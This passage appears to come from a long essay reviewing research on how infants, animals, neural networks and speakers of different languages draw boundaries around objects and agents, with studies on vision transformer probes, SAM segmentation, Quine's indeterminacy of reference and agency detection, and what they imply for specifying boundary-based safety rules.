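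These experiments rely heavily on infants' memory. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* points out that the toys usually go out of sight before the test, and that infants have difficulty remembering the features of things they can't see. In a study by Xu and Carey that Spelke describes, two objects of different shape and colour appeared alternately from behind a screen, and when the screen came down, infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. An infant who fails Woodward's test may therefore understand goals but have forgotten which toy was which.

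Susan Johnson and colleagues (1998) showed 12-month-olds a furry object that turned to one side. Infants looked where it turned if it had a face, or if it had no face but had beeped and flashed in response to their movements and sounds. Chicks use some of the same information as infants. Elena Mascalzoni and colleagues (2010) showed newly hatched chicks an animation in which one object started moving by itself and hit another, which then moved. The chicks preferred to stay near the object that had started by itself.

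Small samples make it risky to rely heavily on any single experiment of this kind. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that all 12 of the six-month-olds they tested preferred a shape that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) published a replication by 37 laboratories, with 567 infants in the analysis. About 49% of the infants who saw the social version chose the helper, which is no better than chance. The infants may still have recognised the climber as an agent without preferring the shape that helped it, but the studies of goals also used small groups, so they call for similar caution.

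Recognising a body by its movement may depend on what kind of body the observer has. MIT's *After lifetime blindness newly sighted can immediately identify human locomotion* (2022) describes two people, aged 7 and 20, who had been almost entirely blind since birth. Within minutes of gaining clear sight, each identified a walking human from a pattern of moving lights, with no outline, in six of eight attempts. Neither recognised the movements of cats or pigeons. The researchers are considering whether the two drew on the feel of their own bodies, but warn that the study was not designed to test this and needs more participants. If they did, having a human body helped them agree with sighted people about what the lights showed, and an observer with a different body might not agree.

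### Where the agent ends

In nearly all these experiments, infants could easily see where the agent, such as the circle or the box, ended, so they never had to decide what was part of each. Woodward's infants saw only an arm and a hand but still attributed a goal, so they evidently did not need to find the rest of the person first.

Spelke and Kinzler say that the object principles do not govern how infants represent agents, who need not be cohesive or move continuously, so these principles may not supply the missing boundary. Some of the evidence comes from Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues (2004), who found that five-month-olds expected a block, but not a person, to move continuously. Rebecca Saxe and colleagues (2006) replied with evidence that infants of the same age do expect people to be solid. Infants may therefore treat a person as a material thing in some respects but not others,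 and it is not clear that they have a single boundary for her.

If infants do combine the two kinds of knowledge, they would take an agent to be whatever moves as a connected whole, starts moving by itself and heads for goals. A woman's coat and bag would count as part of her while she carries them, but her household would not, because its members come and go separately. If she used a powered wheelchair, she and the chair would count as one agent, at least until the infant saw her get out of it. She might well want the chair protected as part of her, but the infant would include it because it moved when she did.

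## Whether trained neural networks find the same objects

Babies and chicks might agree about objects because they inherited the same bias from a common ancestor. Neural networks share no ancestors with either, so inheritance could not explain why a network divided a scene the way people do. But networks learn mostly from photographs that people chose to take, and often from labels that people wrote, so they might learn people's boundaries from those choices and labels.

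### Which patches belong together

A vision transformer, a common kind of image network, divides a picture into a grid of small square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Successive layers then update each list using information from the others. This design doesn't specify which patches show the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether trained networks represent this anyway.

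They left each network unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the lists for two patches, x and y, and estimates the probability that both patches belong to one object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀMy + b)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training determines M and b. The probe multiplies the lists because belonging to the same object is a relation between patches. Suppose a network marked the patches of one cup with +1 and those of another cup with −1. The product of two marks is +1 if the patches come from the same cup and −1 if they don't. Their sum is 0 for patches from different cups but either +2 or −2 for patches from the same cup, so no single cutoff would separate the two cases. In practice, a probe that could only add did clearly worse.

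The correct answers came from outlines that people had drawn around the objects in photographs. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows how much better the probe did on four networks of similar size and design.

| Network | What it learned to do | Best accuracy | Share of the baseline's errors removed |
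|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Describe different views of one image alike, without labels | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised network | Name the main object in an image | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Fill in missing patches | 76.3% | 14% |

Whether a network learns the boundary seems to depend on its training objective. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 benefits from representing objects because they persist from one view of an image to the next. MAE can perhaps fill in a missing patch using only the surrounding colours and textures. The networks also learned from different image collections, so the objective may not explain all of the difference between them. Still, MAE is a problem for the claim that a wide variety of learners arrive at the same boundaries, because it barely represents those boundaries even though it is built much like the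 other networks. But the network with the strongest signal learned without human labels, which suggests that networks do more than copy them.

A probe could do fairly well by recognizing classes, since a patch of car and a patch of road belong to different objects. Li and colleagues therefore made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. DINOv2's early layers grouped patches that looked alike, and its middle layers increasingly picked out individual objects. Its later layers shifted towards classes and grouped all the red cars together. The researchers think the network uses position to keep identical objects apart and then discards that information. The object boundaries found in a single network can therefore depend on which layer is probed.

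To test whether DINOv2 uses this signal, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each list that the probe relied on among the patches of an image. They then retrained the final stage, which outlines individual objects. The average overlap between its outlines and the human ones, measured as the area inside both divided by the area inside either, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINOv2 also got worse at its original training task. Inserting the correct grouping from the human outlines instead raised the overlap from 35.1% to 37.0%. These results suggest that DINOv2 makes some use of the signal, but the experiment assumes that the probe separates grouping from everything else in the lists. If it doesn't, the shuffle also damaged other information. Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that grouping causes better performance.

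### How far the grouping reaches

A high average can be misleading, because patches of the same object are usually close together and a probe could score well just by linking neighbours. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how the result depends on distance. The exact figures deserve some caution because this is a preprint by one independent researcher, although Singal repeated the main measurement with three kinds of probe and two collections of photographs.

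The probe correctly joined 97.5% of pairs from objects that covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of pairs from objects that covered 64 or more. Distance explains most of this difference, since at any given distance the results for large and small objects were similar. The probability of joining two patches of one object followed a simple curve:

P(joined) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The distance d is measured in patches. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 on one of the collections and c was about 0.43. If a woman fills a photograph and her face is 30 patches from her shoes, the first term is less than half a percent of a, so the probe's output for that pair is almost entirely c. The probe was trained on equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so with no information it would output 0.5. An output of 0.43 slightly favours treating her face and her shoes as different things.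 Singal describes c as far above chance at some layers, but whether it is depends on how rarely the probe matches patches of different objects that are just as far apart.

The constant c also seems to track an object's class more than its identity. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A simpler test, which only measured how similar the patches' lists were, showed a gap of about 5 or 6 points. So in a crowded carriage, the signal that connects the woman's shoes to her own face may connect them almost as well to her neighbour's. A rule that relied on this signal might protect "people" as a mass without distinguishing one person from the next.

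A finite range need not prevent a network from finding a whole body. A program could link shoe to ankle, ankle to knee and so on up to the face, as long as no link crossed to the seat or another passenger. Li and colleagues show a picture of overlapping deer in which their probe told the animals apart and even joined separated regions of the same deer. But this is only one picture, and small errors can break long chains of links, as happens when a program traces contours.

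Singal also found that the probe joined a part to its whole, such as a handle to a mug, as readily as it joined two patches of the whole. The probe had learned from outlines of whole objects, so this result may reflect the outlines as much as the network. The probe did no worse on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones of the same size. Four-month-olds needed to see a rod move before they treated its visible ends as one object, whereas these networks had only still pictures.

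### One click, several outlines

A network that outlines objects has to choose how finely to divide the scene. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes SAM, a network from Meta that outlines whatever a user clicks on. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. If SAM could return only one outline, training would push it towards an average of the valid ones. For example, if half the training examples for such a click outlined the shirt and half outlined the whole person, the best single guess would give the shirt a probability of 100% and the person's face 50%, which matches neither outline.

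SAM therefore returns three outlines, each with a confidence score. Training adjusts only the outline closest to the correct answer, so the other two can specialize in different answers. Mintun and colleagues found that three outlines were enough for most cases, because outlines usually nest at most three deep, as whole, part and subpart. Medical images can require more. *Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of a click on dead tissue inside a brain tumour, which could mean the dead tissue, the tumour, one hemisphere, the brain or the whole head.

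On photographs of people, SAM's outlines overlapped the human ones by about 55% after one click and about 90% after three. Mintun and colleagues attribute low scores after a single click to ambiguity. One click on a woman's coat, for example, doesn't show whether the user wants the coat or the whole woman. Their explanation seems right, because two more clicks would not help much if SAM couldn't find a person's edges.

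SAM also agreed fairly well with the outlines in a later version of the Berkeley collection, although it had not trained on those pictures. With its threshold set so that half of its edges matched human ones, it found 93% of the edges people had drawn. Some of its extra edges were sensible, but people had left them out.

This agreement is not independent of human judgment. SAM first trained on public collections of outlined images. Professional annotators then used it to help outline objects in new images, and the researchers suggested that they choose objects they could name or describe. After learning from about 10 million outlines made with annotators' help, SAM produced over a billion more by itself, and the final network trained on those. The outlines SAM produced by itself therefore still derive from people's decisions about what counts as a thing.

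*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) lets users type a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" instead of clicking. A phrase makes clear whether the user means the shirt or the person, but it can leave other things unclear, such as whether "mirror" includes the frame. For the main test, three people outlined the objects for each phrase, and a network's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the three. Human annotators scored 72.8 out of 100 and SAM 3 scored 54.1.

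The score multiplies how well an annotator or network can tell whether the object is present by how well it picks out and outlines each instance. People scored 0.94 out of 1 for presence and 77 out of 100 for the outlines, so most of their shortfall came from the outlines. Some of that shortfall is miscounting or careless drawing, but even people given the same picture and word don't fully agree on what the word covers.

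SAM 3 is ambiguous in the same way as its predecessors. It predicts three outlines for each object it tracks in a video and keeps the one with the highest confidence. Across 37 image datasets, it did no better than the previous version after one click (66.1% overlap against 66.4%) and slightly better after five (85.1% against 84.3%). This would be expected if one click can't determine the right outline, however good the network is. Meta's update *SAM 3.1* (March 2026) mainly speeds up the tracking of several objects at once.

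These systems are better evidence that observers converge on a set of possible boundaries than that they converge on a single one. SAM can outline a woman, her coat or her hand, and a person's click or phrase determines which. A safety rule would have to specify which boundary to use without relying on a person's prompt.

### Whether networks converge in general

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks grow, their internal representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because they are all approaching a shared statistical model of reality. This is close to the convergence part of Wentworth's hypothesis. If it were true, one might expect large networks to share boundaries too.

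The evidence came from pairs of images and captions. An image network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language network does the same with each caption. A similarity score then measures whether images that are alike for one network have captions that are alike for the other. As Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out, large networks can get a high score by accident, for two reasons:

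- **Width.** Large networks use longer lists, and some similarity scores rise with the length of the lists even if the numbers in them are random. Some lists in their comparison held eight times as many numbers as there were image–caption pairs.
- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 24 layers in one and 32 in the other, they would be reporting the highest of 768 scores, which chance alone would make higher than a typical score.

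The researchers correct for this with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions, so that each image gets a random one, and recompute the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. Shuffling destroys any real correspondence but leaves the size of the networks unchanged, so any remaining similarity is accidental. They repeat this many times and set a threshold, τ, that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.40 would shrink to 0.08 if τ were 0.35, but only to 0.37 if τ were 0.05.

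Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using 1,024 images with captions. They first used global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items. Before correction, the main global score had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language network. After correction the correlation was 0.45, and they saw no systematic increase with size.

Local measures held up much better. One finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many match. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours by chance (10 out of 1,023), however long their lists of numbers. The correlation between this score and capability stayed near 0.85. More capable networks increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis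 and regard it as a refinement of Huh's.

Even the surviving agreement provides little evidence about boundaries, because the comparison used a single list of numbers for each image. One network could divide a photograph into a woman and a seat, while another divides it into a woman with half a seat and the other half of the seat. Both could still place the photograph nearest to other pictures of passengers on trains, and the test would find perfect agreement. The comparison included MAE, a type of image network that fails to represent which patches belong together, but a test of whole images cannot detect that difference.

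### Photographs that people took

*Reality and Practice* accepts that representations converge but disputes what they converge on. It argues that the mathematics shows networks approaching a statistic of which things tend to occur together in their data, and that both human practice and physical constraints shape this statistic. If people began to photograph passengers and their luggage differently, the statistic could change even if the passengers stayed the same.

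This concern also applies to DINOv2, even though it was trained without labels. Its training rewards it for describing different views of one image similarly, and those views are most likely to show the same object if the photographer centered one object in the frame. A better test of the influence of shared human data would use footage that nobody composed. Meta describes a possible source, a public collection of more than 10,000 videos from automatic wildlife cameras, with every animal outlined in each frame. Researchers could train a network on the videos alone and use the outlines only to check whether its groupings matched the animals.

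Such footage would also come closer to testing whether networks distinguish agents from other objects. The patch studies used still pictures, in which a network could group the parts of a woman and of a shop mannequin equally well without representing any difference in what they can do. Wildlife video contains some of the cues that infants use, since a deer starts moving by itself and a branch usually moves only when the wind blows it. To show that it had used those cues, a network would have to treat the deer differently from the branch when both were moving, as well as outline the deer accurately.

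## How languages divide bodies, objects and substances

Words in thousands of languages might show whether people draw the same boundaries around things, but only if we can tell what the words refer to. W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that watching and questioning speakers could never establish what a word refers to.

He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations. The man agrees when a rabbit is there and disagrees when it isn't. But "gavagai" might refer to an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit, or to a rabbit stage, meaning a rabbit at one brief moment. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so the man would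 give the same answers whichever meaning was correct.

This problem concerns boundaries because the readings differ on where or when the thing ends. An ear ends where it joins the head, while a rabbit stage ends a moment after it begins. Pointing at more rabbits does not help, however many there are, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

The linguist could point to the ear, then to a foot, and ask whether they are the same gavagai. Whether a "yes" rules out parts depends on how she translates the man's word for "same". If it means "belongs to the same animal as", then "yes" is also the right answer for parts. Quine thought a translator could always make adjustments like this one. EBSCO's *Word and Object by Willard Van Orman Quine* summarizes his thesis as the claim that two systems of translation can both fit everything speakers are disposed to say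 without being equivalent. The indeterminacy of reference is the version of this thesis about what words pick out.

An odd reading of only one word could change what a protective rule protects. A machine told to keep three gavagai alive could stop at one rabbit if it took "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts. If it also read "three" as counting whole animals, it would protect the same rabbits as everyone else.

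One reply to Quine is that learners never consider the odd readings. Imai (1997), in *Origins of word-learning principles*, lists several principles that researchers think guide children, including the whole-object assumption, which is that a new word names a whole thing and not a part of it. If the linguist and the man both learned words this way, her first guess was probably right. (Natural latents offer another reply, but only for observers who already split the scene in the same way.)

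Quine knew that linguists rely on such an assumption. In a passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), he writes that a short expression probably refers to "an enduring and relatively homogeneous object, moving as a whole" against a contrasting background. This is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. But he insisted that the linguist has no objective basis for choosing "rabbit". Even if every child shared the assumption, he would probably have called that a fact about children's habits, not about what "gavagai" refers to.

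A shared habit would be enough to make people agree, which is all the convergence claim requires of people. But it gives no reason to expect agreement from an observer without the habit. So it matters whether children learn the habit from their language or have it before they learn to speak.

### Blickets and piles of cream

Quine also conjectured that children do not distinguish objects from substances until they learn the grammar for doing so, which in English is the contrast between count nouns ("a cup", "two cups") and mass nouns ("some sand"). Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested the conjecture on two-year-olds, many of whom showed no command of this grammar in their own speech.

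An experimenter showed each child an unfamiliar object, such as a T-shaped metal pipe fitting, and said, "This is my blicket." The child then had to choose which of two new displays was the blicket, a plastic fitting of the same shape or a few pieces of metal. On other trials the experimenter named a substance, such as hand cream, and the child chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and the same cream in a different arrangement.

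In the first experiment the objects had complicated shapes and the substances lay in plain heaps, so the children might have noticed shape more in the objects. The second experiment reversed this, using plain solids such as pyramids and half eggs, and creams and powders in elaborate shapes. The results hardly changed. The 24 two-year-olds matched shape and number on 89% of the object trials and 32% of the substance trials. For 24 children about six months older, the figures were 91% and 16%. Among the two-year-olds, command of the grammar was almost uncorrelated with how well a child distinguished objects from substances.

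A preference for whole objects doesn't explain this. When Soja and colleagues asked 12 other two-year-olds which display they would like to play with, without naming anything, the children chose the whole object only 65% of the time.

Barbara Landau and colleagues had proposed that children extend the names of objects by shape. In earlier work by Soja, children of about two and a half chose between an object of the same shape and an intact object of the same material, and they chose by shape only 73% of the time. Soja and colleagues conclude that children know a word names a whole object before they have a good idea of which other objects it covers.

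The experiments are good evidence against Quine's conjecture about children, but not against his thesis that reference is indeterminate. A child who took "blicket" to mean "undetached blicket part" would also have chosen the intact plastic fitting, because the loose pieces of metal are detached.

### Speakers of Japanese and Yucatec Maya

English-speaking toddlers constantly hear phrases like "a cup" and "some sand", and may learn from this grammar before they can use it. Lucy and Gaskins (2003) raise this problem for the 1991 study in *Interaction of Language Type and Referent Type in the Development of Nonverbal Classification Preferences*. Testing children who are learning Japanese avoids the problem, because Japanese grammar does not separate count nouns from mass nouns.

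Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, taught new words to English and Japanese speakers who were early two-year-olds, late two-year-olds, four-year-olds or adults. Imai and Mazuka (2007) describe the results in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*. Speakers of both languages, at every age, treated complex objects, such as a lemon juicer, differently from substances, such as sand. The two language groups differed on simple solids, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax. English speakers extended the word to other things of that shape, Japanese adults extended it to other pieces of wax, and Japanese children were evenly divided.

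Imai and Mazuka repeated the test with the same items but no new words, asking 14 four-year-olds and 15 adults from each language group to pick "what's the same as this". The table gives the percentage of choices that matched shape instead of material.

| | English-speaking adults | Japanese adults | English-speaking four-year-olds | Japanese four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex objects | 95 | 80 | 57 | 63 |
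| Simple objects | 73 | 27 | 45 | 30 |
| Substances | 50 | 17 | 32 | 9 |

The adults chose almost exactly as adults had when learning a word, but the children did not. Only the Japanese children's choices for substances differed reliably from chance. A new word seems to make children settle on one way of sorting. When 28 other Japanese four-year-olds could choose as many items as they liked, they picked both the shape match and the material match on 32% of trials without a new word, but on only 4% with one.

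Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, requires a measuring word whenever a speaker counts something. Its word for a candle means something closer to "wax", so a speaker asks for "one long thin wax". Lucy and Gaskins showed people a plastic comb with a handle and asked whether it was more like a wooden comb with a handle or a plastic comb without one. Over many such sets, 12 Yucatec-speaking adults matched by material 61% of the time and 12 English-speaking adults 23%. Seven-year-olds in both groups matched by material 12% of the time. By age nine, the figure was 42% for Yucatec speakers and 18% for English speakers, which suggests that the difference develops years after children learn the grammar.

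The two groups of adults did not differ reliably (53% and 34%) with soft materials such as creams and beads, which both languages treat as substances. Lucy and Gaskins predicted this, although the 19-point gap might have been reliable in a larger sample.

### Interpreting a noun or seeing a thing

These results could mean that people see different objects, or only that they interpret nouns and questions differently. Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010), in *Words as Windows to Thought*, argue for the second explanation. In "Look at the blicket", "blicket" could be a count noun or a mass noun, but count nouns are more common in English, so an English speaker, unlike a Japanese speaker, has reason to guess that a blicket is a countable thing.

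The same people can answer differently in different languages. Mandarin–English bilinguals extended new words by shape more often when tested in English than in Mandarin. Changing the grammar within English has an even larger effect. In another of Imai and Mazuka's experiments, English-speaking adults chose the shape match for simple objects 79% of the time after hearing a count noun and 15% after a mass noun. They can evidently think of the wax kidney either as a thing or as some wax.

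Li, Dunham and Carey reproduced the difference between languages in five experiments, but not in a sixth that did not require people to interpret a noun or a pronoun standing for one. In that experiment, speakers of English, Japanese and Mandarin rated from 1 to 7 whether unfamiliar things were objects, and gave similar ratings. The need to interpret a pronoun may also explain why Imai and Mazuka found a difference without teaching any words, since their question included "this", for which an English speaker might silently supply a count noun.

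The Yucatec results are harder to explain this way, because the combs were familiar and nobody was guessing what a new word meant. *One Label or Two* also found that Japanese and English labels influenced how similar ordinary objects seemed even to people who had not been asked to name them, although the effect was weaker than when people had been asked. Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), in *Relations between language and thought*, conclude from a wider review that language affects how people process things at the time but does not change their underlying concepts. That fits most of this evidence, including the results from bilinguals, but the change in Yucatec speakers between the ages of seven and nine looks more lasting.

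Even a lasting difference of this kind would be about categories, not boundaries. Someone who matches a comb by its plastic can still see that it is one comb and that it ends at the tips of its teeth. Participants in the experiments were asked what else was like the comb, not where it ended.

Counting is a better test, because counting keys requires deciding where one key stops and the next begins. Barner and colleagues report that both English and Japanese speakers judged six tiny keys to be "more keys" than a few large ones, but judged sugar by volume. They differed over words such as "chocolate", which English uses as both a count noun and a mass noun. English speakers went by number for "more chocolates" and by volume for "more chocolate", and Japanese speakers' answers fell in between.

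Children also seem to count things as individuals before they have grammar for it. In one test, an experimenter puts four balls into a box, lets the child take one out and secretly removes the rest. Twelve-month-olds stop searching after the first ball, as if they did not distinguish one from several. Children learning English start to keep searching at about 22 months, when they begin to use plurals. Children learning Japanese or Mandarin make the distinction at the same age, although those languages do not require plurals, which suggests that children do not learn it from plural grammar.

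### Hands and arms

Languages differ much more in how they name the parts of a body. In *Hand and Arm*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, Brown finds that 228 of 617 languages (37%) have one word for both the hand and the arm, such as the Czech *ruka*. Fewer languages, 72 of 593 (12%), have one word for both the hand and the fingers, according to Brown's *Finger and Hand*. Some languages divide the limb elsewhere. Gurindji, an Australian language described in APiCS's *'Hand' and 'arm'*, has one word for the hand and forearm together and another for the upper arm.

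Brown counts a language as combining hand and arm if any of its words covers both, so his figures overstate how many languages cannot name the hand separately. Semai, spoken on the Malay Peninsula, has a word that covers both but also one that means only the arm.

Languages near the equator are more likely to use one word for both the hand and the arm. In Brown's sample, 52% of the languages between about 10° south and 36° north do this, compared with 21% of those outside that range. He and Stanley Witkowski proposed that sleeves and gloves make the hand stand out from the arm, so people in cold places are more likely to name it separately. The pattern also holds within some language families. Among the Uto-Aztecan languages of North America, 1 of the 8 spoken north of 34° north uses one word for both, compared with 9 of the 13 spoken further south.

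But 59 of the 60 native languages of Australia and Tasmania in the sample have separate words for hand and arm, across some 30 degrees of latitude. Czech, Russian and most of their relatives use one word for both, despite cold winters. Brown had no detailed data on temperature or clothing, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the boundaries people name depend partly on what they wear, even though the anatomy is the same everywhere.

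The variation in naming does not show that Czech speakers fail to see the wrist. Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Cross-Cultural Insights into Body Part Naming*, report that earlier research found both universal tendencies and cultural differences, and they use network analysis to compare vocabularies on a larger scale. Such comparisons show which parts share a name, but testing whether speakers perceive the parts differently would require a task without names, such as asking them to mark where a limb divides. A rule about hands would still need careful translation, because a Czech patient who lets a robot touch her *ruka* may have agreed to more than her hand. A rule that protected her whole body would not depend on where the word for one part stops.

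People seem to agree about whole things that hold together and move as one, but vary in how they name parts and classify substances and simple shapes. The agreement about moving things needs more testing. In Lucy's earlier picture tasks, English and Yucatec speakers responded similarly to animals, but the objects in the word-learning experiments did not move by themselves. To test this better, researchers might teach speakers of many languages a word for a hermit crab, which carries a shell it did not grow, and then ask whether the word applies to the crab without its shell and to the empty shell. Their answers would show whether they agree about what counts as part of an animal when it moves together with something it carries, as a woman does with her phone.

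## Seeing agents where others see none

Two people can agree exactly where a thing ends and still disagree about whether it is an agent. A rule that protects agents' boundaries depends on both judgments, because a machine following it would protect only what it considered an agent.

People are quick to see agents, even in cartoons of simple shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The students then wrote down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. All the others described living things; two students saw birds, and most of the rest saw people. Nineteen told a connected story, often about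 two men fighting over a woman.

Apart from that one student, the viewers agreed about which shapes were acting. They all said that the triangles and the disc moved the door, never that the door moved them. We would expect this if the viewers relied on whether a shape started moving by itself, a cue that infants also use, since the triangles and the disc did.

Heider and Simmel also played the film backwards to 44 other students. All but two described human actions, though their stories varied much more. One was about a man struggling with fate, another a prisoner and his executioner, and another parents arguing over a child. Heider and Simmel had asked what kind of person each shape was, which may have prompted the students to see people, but did not prompt them to agree on what those people were doing.

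Heider and Simmel's film is weak evidence that people see agents by default, because they animated it to suggest a story. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) reports a study that included clips without a story. The 37 participants called the movement intentional in 96.2% of clips that showed something like a chase, 10.3% of clips in which shapes bounced off each other mechanically, and 55.1% of clips in which shapes moved at random. The last figure could mean that about half the participants saw intention in random movement and half did not, or that each participant's answer varied from clip to clip. In either case, the participants presumably did not believe that the shapes wanted anything.

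### What it costs to miss a predator

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that people often mistake other things for humanlike beings, and that religious belief grows out of these mistakes. In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive (or hyperactive) agency detection device. The evolutionary argument for it is that a walker loses little by mistaking a boulder for a bear but may die from the opposite mistake.

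Suppose an animal hears a rustle and, given everything it knows, the probability that a predator made it is p. If the animal runs and there is no predator, it wastes some energy, a loss of 1. If it stays and there is a predator, the loss is 1,000. The expected loss is 1 − p from running and 1,000p from staying, so running is better when 1,000p > 1 − p, or when p is greater than 1/1001 (about 0.1%). If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 1/2.

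Suppose a rabbit and a bear hear the same twig snap, and each puts the probability of a fox at 1%. For the rabbit, staying has an expected loss of 10 and running an expected loss of 0.99, so it runs, and it is right to do so even though there will be no fox 99 times in 100. For the bear, missing a fox is no worse than reacting to nothing. If either mistake is a loss of 1, staying has an expected loss of 0.01, so the bear stays. Someone watching might conclude that the two animals disagreed about whether a fox was there, although their beliefs are identical.

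The argument from the consequences of error therefore supports a cautious response, but not necessarily a false belief. The rabbit could run even if it believed the noise was almost certainly the wind. Guthrie makes the stronger claim that people perceive "what matters most" rather than what is most likely. Evolution may have worked that way, since an animal that overestimated the danger would also run. But an animal with accurate beliefs and a low threshold for running would escape just as often, and its beliefs would be more useful for other purposes. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2019) also questions how people could rely on a device so prone to false alarms to coordinate a hunt for large game.

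The distinction also affects how to test the hypothesis. The psychologist Ryan McKay pointed out to Maij and colleagues that if one mistake is more harmful than the other, anyone who weighs the consequences sensibly will lean towards the less harmful one. Researchers could detect a built-in bias only when the two mistakes are equally harmful.

### Looking for the bias under threat

In most of their experiments, Maij and colleagues hid a human figure in noise. Twelve moving dots marked the joints of someone walking, among 48, 96 or 192 distracting dots. On half the trials the experimenters scrambled the twelve dots, so that there was no walker. From the share of walkers that a person reports (the hit rate, H) and the share of scrambled displays that the person mistakes for walkers (the false alarm rate, F), one can calculate two things:

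- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "no agent".

Suppose Ann reports seeing a walker in 60% of the displays that contain one and 20% of the scrambled displays, while Ben does so in 80% and 40%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.10, so they are equally good at telling walkers from scrambled dots. But Ann's bias is +0.29 and Ben's is −0.29, and his overall rate of reporting a walker is 20 percentage points higher.

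A hypersensitive detector should make people more like Ben, especially when they feel threatened. Maij and colleagues ran six experiments with 233 people in total, using threatening pictures, horror music and a dark virtual basement. None of these increased the bias towards seeing agents. In the five experiments that used walkers or hidden voices, people leaned towards "no agent". False alarms were common, at 26.1% of the trials that had no agent, but people missed real agents at an even higher rate. They leaned slightly towards seeing agents only in the experiment with moving shapes.

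Some of the threats were weak. In one experiment, snakes and guns made people no more anxious than the comparison pictures, which included dirty toilets and cockroaches. The basement raised anxiety from 1.80 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, but people there heard no more voices in the noise than they did in a virtual desert. The threat was also unrelated to the agents people were listening for, which may explain why it didn't make them hear more voices.

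Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, made the agents themselves the source of the threat. Participants spent five minutes in a foggy virtual forest and were told to press a button whenever they detected one of the beings that lived there, though there were none. Some participants heard a recording that described the beings as hostile, and others heard one that described them as neutral. In a final sample of 199, those who expected hostile beings averaged 4.89 false detections, compared with 3.08 for the others. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .060).

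The researchers conclude that this casts doubt on a detector triggered by threat. That conclusion may be too strong, because the difference was in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and a further test could not rule out a meaningful effect. People who reported more anxiety also reported more beings, but they filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so the beings they thought they saw may have caused the anxiety.

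### Expecting to find someone

Andersen thinks that no special bias towards agents is needed to explain why people see agents that are not there. On his account, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and combines the prediction with the evidence, so people see an absent agent when they strongly expect one and the evidence is poor. This would explain why people did not become more inclined to answer "agent" when experimenters made the pictures noisier, a result that is awkward for Guthrie and Barrett.

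Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) tested how expectations affected 74 people looking for a walker in visual noise. They told one group that 75% of the displays contained a walker and the other group that 25% did, though the true figure was 50%. The group told 75% answered "yes" more often, and the gap was largest when the noise was worst.

Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. Suppose one person expects 75% of displays to show a walker and another expects 25%, so their starting odds of a walker are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. If a noisy display fits scrambled dots twice as well as it fits a walker, the odds become 3 to 2 and 1 to 6, or probabilities of 60% and 14%. If both choose the likelier answer, the first says yes and the second says no. If a clearer display fits scrambled dots 20 times as well, the probabilities are about 13% and 2%, and both say no.

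*Agency detection in predictive minds* (Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier virtual forest experiment, in which people who expected to meet agents made many more false detections than people who did not. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but by much less. Andersen and colleagues suggest that religious teaching may work in the same way, by leading believers to expect spirits in certain places, so that some have experiences that seem to confirm the teaching. The evidence on believers is mixed. In one study that Andersen reviews, they saw more faces in scenery than sceptics did, while in another they were better than sceptics at telling faces from houses.

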